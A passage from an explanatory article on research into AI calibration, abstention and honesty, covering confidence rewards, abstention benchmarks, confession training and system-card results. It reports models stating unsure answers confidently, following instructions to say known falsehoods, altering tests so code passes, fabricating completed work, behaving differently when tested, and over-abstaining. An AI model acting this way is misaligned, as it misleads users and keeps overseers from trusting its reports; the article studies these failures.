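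In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, training with the new reward reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10. The second model matched that figure and had better discrimination (0.78 against 0.67). Briefly training the model on example analyses beforehand also raised the new method's discrimination to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model forget some of what it had learned.

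They also checked whether the benefit came from the reward or from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis only reduced its calibration error on familiar questions from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points without the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, though the analysis also helped. All these tests used questions with short answers, so they don't show that the method would work for the long coding tasks on which models forecast so poorly.

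### Questions that have no answer

A question may have no correct answer because it leaves out a necessary fact or assumes something false. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets to test whether 20 leading models would decline to answer such questions, as well as questions whose answers are unknown, depend on opinion or have changed over time. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason before answering made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers most often train reasoning.

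The reward that Damani and colleagues criticize is a likely reason that models give numerical answers to unsolvable problems. If training gives the same score to "this can't be solved" and to a wrong number, a model never scores lower by supplying a number. Training problems also usually have solutions, so a model gets little practice at recognizing unsolvable ones.

As with a robot that refuses every task, a model's abstention score means little without its accuracy on questions that do have answers.

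Some newer models abstain often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model handled questions with false premises honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. On factual questions in several languages, Mythos Preview was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time. If its remaining answers were all correct, it was right on about 73% of the questions it attempted.

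The summary calls this "well-calibrated rather than overconfident", but those figures can't establish calibration because they don't show how many of the "Unsure" questions the model would have got right. Abstaining was sensible if it would have got only a tenth of them right, but far too cautious if it would have got 80% right. A tester could find out by running the test again and requiring an answer to every question.

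### Not knowing and not saying

A model may answer an impossible question because nothing in its internal activity distinguishes that question from a solvable one. It may also have the relevant information but not express it. The first failure requires better self-assessment, and the second requires training that rewards accurate reports.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds the second failure in reasoning models. The models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but did not abstain when it wasn't. This doesn't prove that a model could have reported the information if asked, because a probe trained to read a model's activity can find a pattern that plays no part in how the model writes its answer.

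The experiment by Damani and colleagues contains similar evidence. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence on familiar questions had a discrimination of 0.50, no better than chance. The probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers scored 0.72, so its outputs contained useful information that its stated percentages didn't convey. On unfamiliar questions, the word probabilities scored only 0.60, while the stated confidence of the model trained with the new reward scored 0.68, so better reporting of that information probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

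The problem also occurs in leading commercial models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A user who saw only the answer couldn't tell that the model was unsure.

Instructions can also pressure models into making false statements. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to say things it knew were false, when it judged the harm to be low. The MASK test measures how readily models make false statements under this kind of pressure. A model can score well on it and still be inaccurate, because it can sincerely repeat something false that it learned in training.

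### Training a model to confess

In late 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and stating whether it had followed them. The aim was to get an honest report even when the main answer was misleading. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting that it had cheated on a task.

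The design follows the same principle as a proper scoring rule, since it rewards an accurate report of a bad result more than a false report of a good one. It also covers things a confidence percentage would not reveal, such as a coding agent confessing that it had altered a test to make its program pass.

OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehavior, such as inventing facts, ignoring instructions and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. Averaged across these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. Those cases would be about 9% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half the runs, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI also found that training made confessions only modestly more honest, because the model often confessed honestly without it.

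A confession doesn't prevent the misbehavior, so it helps only if a person or program reads it before the damage is done. It also requires the model to detect its own fault. An agent that wrongly believes its repair works can sincerely report that it followed every instruction. Most of the overconfident coding forecasts may be honest mistakes like this, and rewarding honesty would not correct them unless the model also got better at finding its mistakes.

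The grader is another weak point, because training may reward a plausible partial confession if the grader can't tell it from a full one. Researchers can design tests so that they know what the model did, but in ordinary work they often have no way to know.

### What the developers report

The large AI companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's September 2026 results show why abstention and accuracy should be reported together. On factual questions without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would have ranked Mythos 5.1 higher, but its net accuracy was slightly lower. If "net" means correct answers minus incorrect ones, as in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe, the additional answers were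 wrong slightly more often than they were right.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra focus more on honesty about completed work. *Futurum Group's OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's account of the system card, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks. Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol and fabricated completed work much less often. These results don't measure how often Astra gives a wrong date or overestimates its chance of fixing a program.

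The experiment by Kalai and colleagues included a Google model, though all the models it tested have since been superseded. Without the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 28% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 30%. But some evaluators define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. By that measure, Gemini's rate was about 97%, because it almost never abstained, and Claude's was about 48%.

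The most useful measure depends on whether the user can check the answers. Gemini answered 71% of the questions correctly and Claude 37%, so a user who can easily check answers might prefer Gemini. For a user who can't, the useful figure is the share of attempted answers that were wrong, which was 28% for Gemini and 45% for Claude, even though Claude abstained on a third of the questions.

The companies choose and run most of the tests in their own system cards, as BAE Systems did with its monitor. Outside tests would help, but models can also behave differently when they detect a test. A model that reports its work honestly because it has recognized a test may still invent a result for a customer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. In a revision six days after publication, OpenAI added that an absence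 of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".
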